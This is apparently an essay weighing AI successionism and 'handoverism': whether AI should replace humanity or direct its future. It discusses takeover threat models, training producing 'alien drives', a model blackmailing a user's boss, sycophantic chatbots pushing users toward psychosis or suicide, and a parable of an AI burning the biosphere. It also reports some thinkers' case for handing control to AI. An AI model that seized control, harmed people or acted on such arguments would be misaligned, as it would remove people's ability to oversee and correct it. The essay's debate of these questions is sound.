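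Yudkowsky replied that nature is "wonderful but also pretty horrifying", and that he did not want to gamble on a blind process. He could also have pointed out that Sandberg's comparison puts humanity in the position of natural selection. Judged by reproductive success, contraception is a failure. We are happy with how things turned out because we are the ones who escaped selection's control, but with AI we would be the ones losing control.

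Still, Sandberg has a point against the simplest version of the paperclip story. A process with one crude criterion can produce minds with many rich goals, so training an AI on a single measure need not produce a mind that wants a single thing. At the same panel, Yudkowsky said that an AI with "a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would seem to you just like an AI with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things, but not to give you a billion dollars. That is a reasonable warning about our safety, but a successionist is asking whether the AI's world would be worth having without us, and a thousand objectives might make that world more interesting than one would. Yudkowsky would say that the world could still lack something needed for that to matter, such as anyone who could feel interest.

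### Whether AIs learn human values from human writing

Biological evolution may be the wrong comparison for a language model, which starts by learning to predict billions of human documents. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to language models. His argument starts from the number of options that any agent faces. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No machine can score them all, so an intelligent system must ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant.

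Heylighen says that values direct animals' attention to what matters for survival, through pain, taste and fear. Language models learn what is relevant from people's writing, and they learn human values along with it because the writing mixes the two. If a user asks for a system that maximizes paperclip production, the model assembles a plan from steps that seem plausible given everything it has read. Heylighen says there is zero probability that it would propose feeding human flesh into the factory.

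Heylighen is right that no agent can examine every possibility, but the filter it uses need not consist of human values. Chess programs can't examine every sequence of moves either, so they rely on learned or built-in rules of thumb about which positions lead to victory. They beat every human, though their only goal is winning. A paperclip maximizer could similarly learn which situations tend to lead to paperclips. Heylighen's argument shows that a capable mind needs some learned sense of what matters to its goals, but a parasitic wasp has such a sense without having human values.

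His stronger claim is the factual one about language models, but some of his own examples count against it. He warns that a model trying to save a user's job might dig up incriminating evidence and blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this. If plausibility ruled out unethical steps, the model would not need that training. He also says that training on human approval has made models sycophantic, and that chatbots have encouraged some users further into paranoia, psychosis or suicide. People rewarded models for pleasing them, although they wanted models that would help them.

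Yudkowsky and Soares expect much worse gaps of this kind, because training for a behaviour does not determine what a mind ends up wanting. Their book compares training to the evolution of taste. Natural selection favoured eating energy-rich food, but people now make sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI rewarded for kind answers might want to be kind, or it might want something that merely accompanied kind answers during training and would no longer do so once the AI had new options. *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Soares, calls such results "alien drives". In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky forecasts a superintelligence that "does not want anything we recognize as valuable or meaningful".

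They show that good behaviour in training is compatible with bad goals, but not how often the two go together, which is an empirical question about particular training methods. At the January panel, Yudkowsky said that getting "a little baby AI" to say the right things today doesn't show whether it will still be on your side when it is vastly smarter. That is a reason to be uncertain, but his forecast is far more confident than uncertainty alone would justify.

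Even if Heylighen is right about everything, his views do not support the successionists either. He believes that language models have no feelings or drives of their own, because they have no living body to maintain, and that they hold human values only as preferences acquired from text. If only such models existed, they might produce many admirable statements about friendship without any of them having a friend.

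### How little an AI would need to care

An AI might also absorb a little human kindness. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, made this case in 2023 in comments on Soares's post about cosmopolitan values. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he objected to the claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill everyone for their atoms.

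Christiano argued that people care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. For example, they would like actual cows to get what the cows want, and don't just enjoy the sight of them. If an AI had even a trace of this attitude, it might spend a trillionth of its resources on existing humans. That could be plenty, because a trillionth of the Sun's output alone is nearly twenty times as much power as humanity now uses.

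Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a series of accidents: our ancestors had to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who was related to whom and used empathy to predict one another, among other things. As Christiano understood him, this gave aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the list. If many separate things can each make a mind kinder, other minds will probably be shaped by some such influences too. The effects should also average out. The total of ten independent influences of similar size varies only about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single one does, so humans are less likely to be an outlier.

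He added that AIs have some obvious influences of this sort, since they learn to imitate humans and training rewards them for treating humans well. He thought such considerations could bring the probability of kindness down to about 50% or somewhat lower, but that putting it near zero "seems like a joke". He found one reply compelling: evolution shaped our kindness while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter and might train the kindness away. But he expected this only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training.

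Soares agreed that a trillionth might be enough if the AI spent it in exactly the right way. He doubted that it would, because there are so many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences. An AI could grant every wish as people made it, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive. It is also unclear what the AI should do for a baby, whose present wishes don't include growing up. Soares doubted that even humans have the attitude Christiano described. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend the money helping them develop into creatures that understand friendship.

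Christiano replied that this made helping sound much harder than it is. If those you are trying to help clearly hate your plan, you try a different one, and you don't need a theory of their ideal preferences to notice that they would rather not die. This seems right about survival. Soares's worry is more convincing about what happens afterwards, since people could accept a long series of changes one at a time and end up with a result they would never have chosen. By the end of the exchange, Soares gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans but warp them in some direction it prefers, perhaps at least one chance in a thousand. Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano said that this was quite possible, and that he was arguing only against complete indifference.

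How much kindness training leaves in an AI is an empirical question, although the two men also disagreed about what would count as kindness. Even if Christiano is right, existing people would get a small, comfortable part of the universe, and the AI would use nearly all the rest for its other goals. Christiano suggested that people such as Hanson and Sutton are less troubled by this because they don't expect the rest to be barren. In his summary of their view, stories about paperclips depend on the unrealistic assumption that what AIs create will be "sterile and uninteresting".

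## Which successors the critics would accept

If AIs might build something valuable and unfamiliar of their own, preferring a future shaped by human values can look like bigotry. Page meant something like this when he called Musk a specieist. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky has an imagined critic make this charge and argue that humanity should let the future go its own way instead of binding it to the "laughably primitive prejudices" of "four-limbed Squishy Things".

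Yudkowsky answers that he would welcome a galaxy of beings who look nothing like him, whose pleasures he cannot share and whose life stories he could never understand. But the wish for a varied and surprising future is also a value. Only some humans hold it, and a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to act on it, so giving up human values in order to be open-minded would mean giving up open-mindedness too.

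The alien galaxy example deals with the accusation that Yudkowsky cares about bodies or ancestry, but he still judges that galaxy by his own standards, and one could ask why these should count for more than the AI's. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, raised a related doubt in MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), a podcast conversation that touched on species succession and the moral value of consciousness. By one listener's account, when Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things, Wolfram asked what "bad" really meant, and Yudkowsky seemed frustrated that Wolfram wouldn't simply say that everyone dying is bad. Wolfram's question is reasonable, but it also applies to successionists when they call the AI's future good.

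Yudkowsky and Soares gave a fuller answer in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025). They say that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and they call this concern cosmopolitan. Most possible minds do not share it, however, and a superintelligence that lacked it would probably use up its region of the universe and prevent any other civilization from existing there.

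The critics would be glad, in the distant future and with guardrails, to have some neighbours who cared nothing for variety or sentience, but they object to giving such a mind absolute power. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, Karl Popper's observation that the intolerant may destroy a society that tolerates them without limit. The comparison depends on one mind getting far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, so it is weaker if power stays divided among many AIs.

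In 2023, Soares wrote a parable against the hope that a complex future would be good enough. An engineer who is turning up the computing power on a text-predicting AI doubts that it will be obsessed with a single thing. A colleague replies that humans would look obsessed to a being that wanted titanium cubes, because we would fill galaxies with happy civilizations and never spare one for cubes. The engineer answers that at least the AI's values won't be simple, and that complexity is good. The AI then becomes superintelligent. It burns every human and the whole biosphere for fuel, does the same to young alien civilizations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human-shaped figures dance to satisfy drives it picked up in training. No two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it dismantled itself long ago because continuing to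 exist was not the most efficient way to get more shows.

Christiano's complaint about sterile examples applies to the parable as a forecast, but the parable works better as an argument against people who think complexity is valuable in itself. L Rudolf L, a blogger who also posts on LessWrong, makes the same point using Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure that is roughly the length of the shortest program that could produce a thing. By that measure, the most complex possible universe is random noise.

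### What a good successor would need

Yudkowsky lists what he would want a future civilization to have:

- sentient beings
- experiences that they enjoy
- variety in those experiences
- ties to something besides their own pleasant feelings
- learning, discovery and free choice

He says these short phrases hide a lot of detail, so no programmer could use them as a specification. But none of them mentions humans, and an AI civilization could in principle have them all.

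The first two items require consciousness, and the rest matter much less without it. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that a superintelligence won't necessarily be conscious "in the ways that count". If every mind capable of running a civilization has to be conscious, then an AI would at least experience its own puppet shows for as long as it kept itself running. If consciousness requires a living body, then no one in a civilization of gentle and curious machines would experience anything, just as in the puppet theatre, and an outside observer might never realize this.

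Asking AIs whether they are conscious would not settle the question, because pressures unrelated to the truth shape their answers. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out that companies often instruct their AIs to deny being conscious, while in less controlled settings AI characters that claim consciousness are better at getting help from people.

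Yudkowsky and Soares also care about how a successor comes to power. They call wiping out humanity a grotesque tragedy in its own right and say that supervillains kill everyone who gets in the way of their vision, so even a worthwhile successor would fail their standard if it began by exterminating us. They don't want humans to control everything forever, either. They describe a civilization that kept 21st-century values for all time as dystopian, and they can imagine people eventually stepping back to let new kinds of minds develop in "free, weird, and wild ways". But someone has to choose the starting point for those minds, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people today are badly equipped to do that.

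### The utilitarian objection

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on favouring the human species, even though many people who make it consider themselves impartial. He has in mind effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. They often reason that extinction would destroy an astronomically valuable future while delay would only postpone it, so even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. This makes sense for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind. But after an AI takeover, the AIs would remain and might build a civilization across the galaxy. Utilitarians count well-being wherever it occurs, so they need a reason to think the AIs would have less of it, and Barnett says they rarely offer one.

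The fragility argument, if it is right, gives a reason to expect that successor AIs would lack value. But utilitarians want fewer things than Yudkowsky does. Someone who cares only about total happiness would accept endless replays of bliss, and would object to a world without conscious experience only because nobody in it would enjoy anything. Barnett leans toward a kind of utilitarianism on which it is good for minds to get what they want, and he thinks that a mind can matter whatever it is made of. On that view, an AI that got the paperclips it wanted might add some value to the world.

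Barnett also says that we know so little about AI civilizations that they could as easily be better than ours as worse. That kind of uncertainty isn't enough to support his conclusion. If an AI civilization would be worth 90% as much as a human one on average, a takeover would destroy a tenth of an astronomically large value, and the argument for caution would hardly change. That argument fails only if AI civilizations would be worth about as much as ours or more on average. A small chance of something vastly better than human civilization could raise the average that far, so a utilitarian can't rule out such a high average just by showing that most AI futures would be dull.

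Barnett also considers how a pause in AI development would affect people alive now. Suppose there is a 2% risk that AI kills everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would lower each person's risk of being killed by AI by one percentage point. But about 68 million people would die in each of those years, and if AI-driven medicine could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of everyone alive. For the pause to save as many people as it lets die, each year of delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

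One commenter agreed that pausing would be a mistake if future people did not matter and the pause cut the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but he expected a notably bigger cut. Barnett's figure also rests on the generous assumption that AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. For someone who thinks extinction is as likely as Yudkowsky does, the same calculation strongly favours waiting, provided that people use the time well.

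### Objections to replacement by something better

Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of transhumanism, complains that many opponents of successionism also want posthumans to replace humanity, and disagree with the successionists mainly about which posthumans. This is partly fair to Yudkowsky and Soares. They hope that humanity will transform itself, and they speak of "humans (or our descendants)" living alongside alien civilizations. They don't say that any humans of the present kind must remain. They would presumably call this growing up, and they would insist that nobody be killed or forced into it. But a person who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue more or less as it is has less in common with them than their opposition to AI might suggest.

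Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who writes against successionism, objects to replacing humanity even with a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. She says she would be very concerned that a large fraction of the AI safety community endorses such a replacement if she didn't consider the risk of extinction from AI low. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required "biological meat-humans". But she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and she would not let anyone sterilize her relatives to make room for smarter and kinder people.

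She accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next, and compares it to our evolution from apes. In her example of the wrong kind of change, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees, and take over the planet.

A commenter replied to Panickssery that he also had a hardwired preference, for hurting people who oppose him, and that he worked very hard to sideline it. The fact that an attachment is innate doesn't show that we should act on it. But Panickssery doesn't need to show that everyone ought to share hers. Most people do want their descendants to inherit the world, and a project that would override this wish needs a better justification than its supporters' confidence that the successors would be nicer.

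L Rudolf L divides successionism into two kinds. Under *control successionism*, humans no longer steer the future. Under *experiential successionism*, humans are no longer the beings whose experiences make the world matter, and a universe with only AIs could be as good as ours or better. He finds mild forms of losing control "entirely reasonable". Incorruptible AIs, for example, might make new kinds of government possible. He objects much more strongly to the idea that people shouldn't even make choices about their own lives, and to a world without any organic life to experience it.

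L Rudolf L illustrates successionist reasoning with a walk in a forest. A stranger offers to replace the trees with something even more like a forest, made of plastic plants and drones. The walker says that real plants grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The stranger promises plastic plants with more of each property, and calls the walker's attachment to real ones backward. He argues that nobody can list everything they like about a forest, let alone about love or happiness, so a successor that maximized the listed properties might lose the rest.

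One reader asked how hard he had tried to imagine a forest that was really better. The reader's own version had redwood-sized trees with natural handholds and walkways, peaches, fireflies, bears that never attack people, and no mosquitoes. Loggers have already cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, so today's woods are far from original. Another reader thought the stranger was clearly right. The parable is a good warning against replacing something with a description of it, but it doesn't show that the original can't be improved. Still, the reader who imagined the better forest would not put it everywhere, because "there is value in variety".

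L Rudolf L also recommends a certain territoriality, meaning that people may defend their place in the universe without first proving that they deserve it. The same reader pointed out that an AI could use this principle to claim the whole universe, and that its makers could use it to justify continuing to build the AI. So territoriality gives humans no special protection if it applies to everyone. It works better when combined with a rule against taking what others already have, but humans might still gradually lose control without anyone breaking that rule.

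Kulveit writes mainly about why successionism spreads. People who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to be the heroes of their own lives. They can relieve this tension by adopting an ideology in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future is good, so he expects such ideologies to spread whether or not they are true. A commenter objected that he was psychologizing his opponents before answering them, and that one could write a similar essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping worries about the beliefs of people who expect doom.

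He thinks successionism is false and gives his reasons in an appendix. One is that supporters defend the modest claim that some kind of succession may someday be desirable, then treat this as support for whichever kind is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Another is that AIs may get better at persuading people without getting better at moral philosophy, so if they persuaded us, that would be little evidence that they were right. He would leave the decision to a much wiser humanity, which might choose succession after long reflection.

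### Handing control to an AI that shares our values

Many people in AI would not wait that long. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but let AI direct its future. It quotes Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

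The fragility of value gives no reason to refuse an AI that shares our values. Yudkowsky warns against letting go of the steering wheel because he wants human values to go on shaping the future, and with such an AI they would. But fragility does affect how sure people need to be that an AI shares those values. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that such an AI was benevolent, and merely satisfying ourselves that it was is a low standard if a small mistake can ruin everything. In Cross and colleagues' model, an agent can agree with humans about nearly every outcome and still bring about the worst one.

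Teslo has another objection, which would apply even if the AI were certain to be good. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. Defenders of handover can answer that people value running their own lives, so an AI that shared their values would let them. Free choice is on Yudkowsky's list, and one of Panickssery's readers suggested that a world with the right values could leave people their disagreements and let them make mistakes. But people would have these freedoms only as long as the AI allowed them. Some political philosophers hold that a slave with a kind and permissive master is still not free. If they are right, people may want a kind of freedom that an AI cannot give them while it rules.

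The dispute reached the AI companies' leaders in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, who both compete with Anthropic, had spoken in favor of human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

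Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as handover. A city that let AI drive every ambulance could still vote to bring back human drivers, but a handover in Teslo's sense might leave nobody able to reverse it.

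Many who expect a handover do not particularly want one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls their belief a "silent consensus". He told an audience at Harvard that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Sutton also argues that the handover is inevitable, but he is enthusiastic about it.

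Opponents of handover still need a plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by monitoring AIs closely and using well-aligned ones to keep other AIs too weak to endanger the world. But that would require a limit on how fast AI advances, and by Mowshowitz's account Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence.
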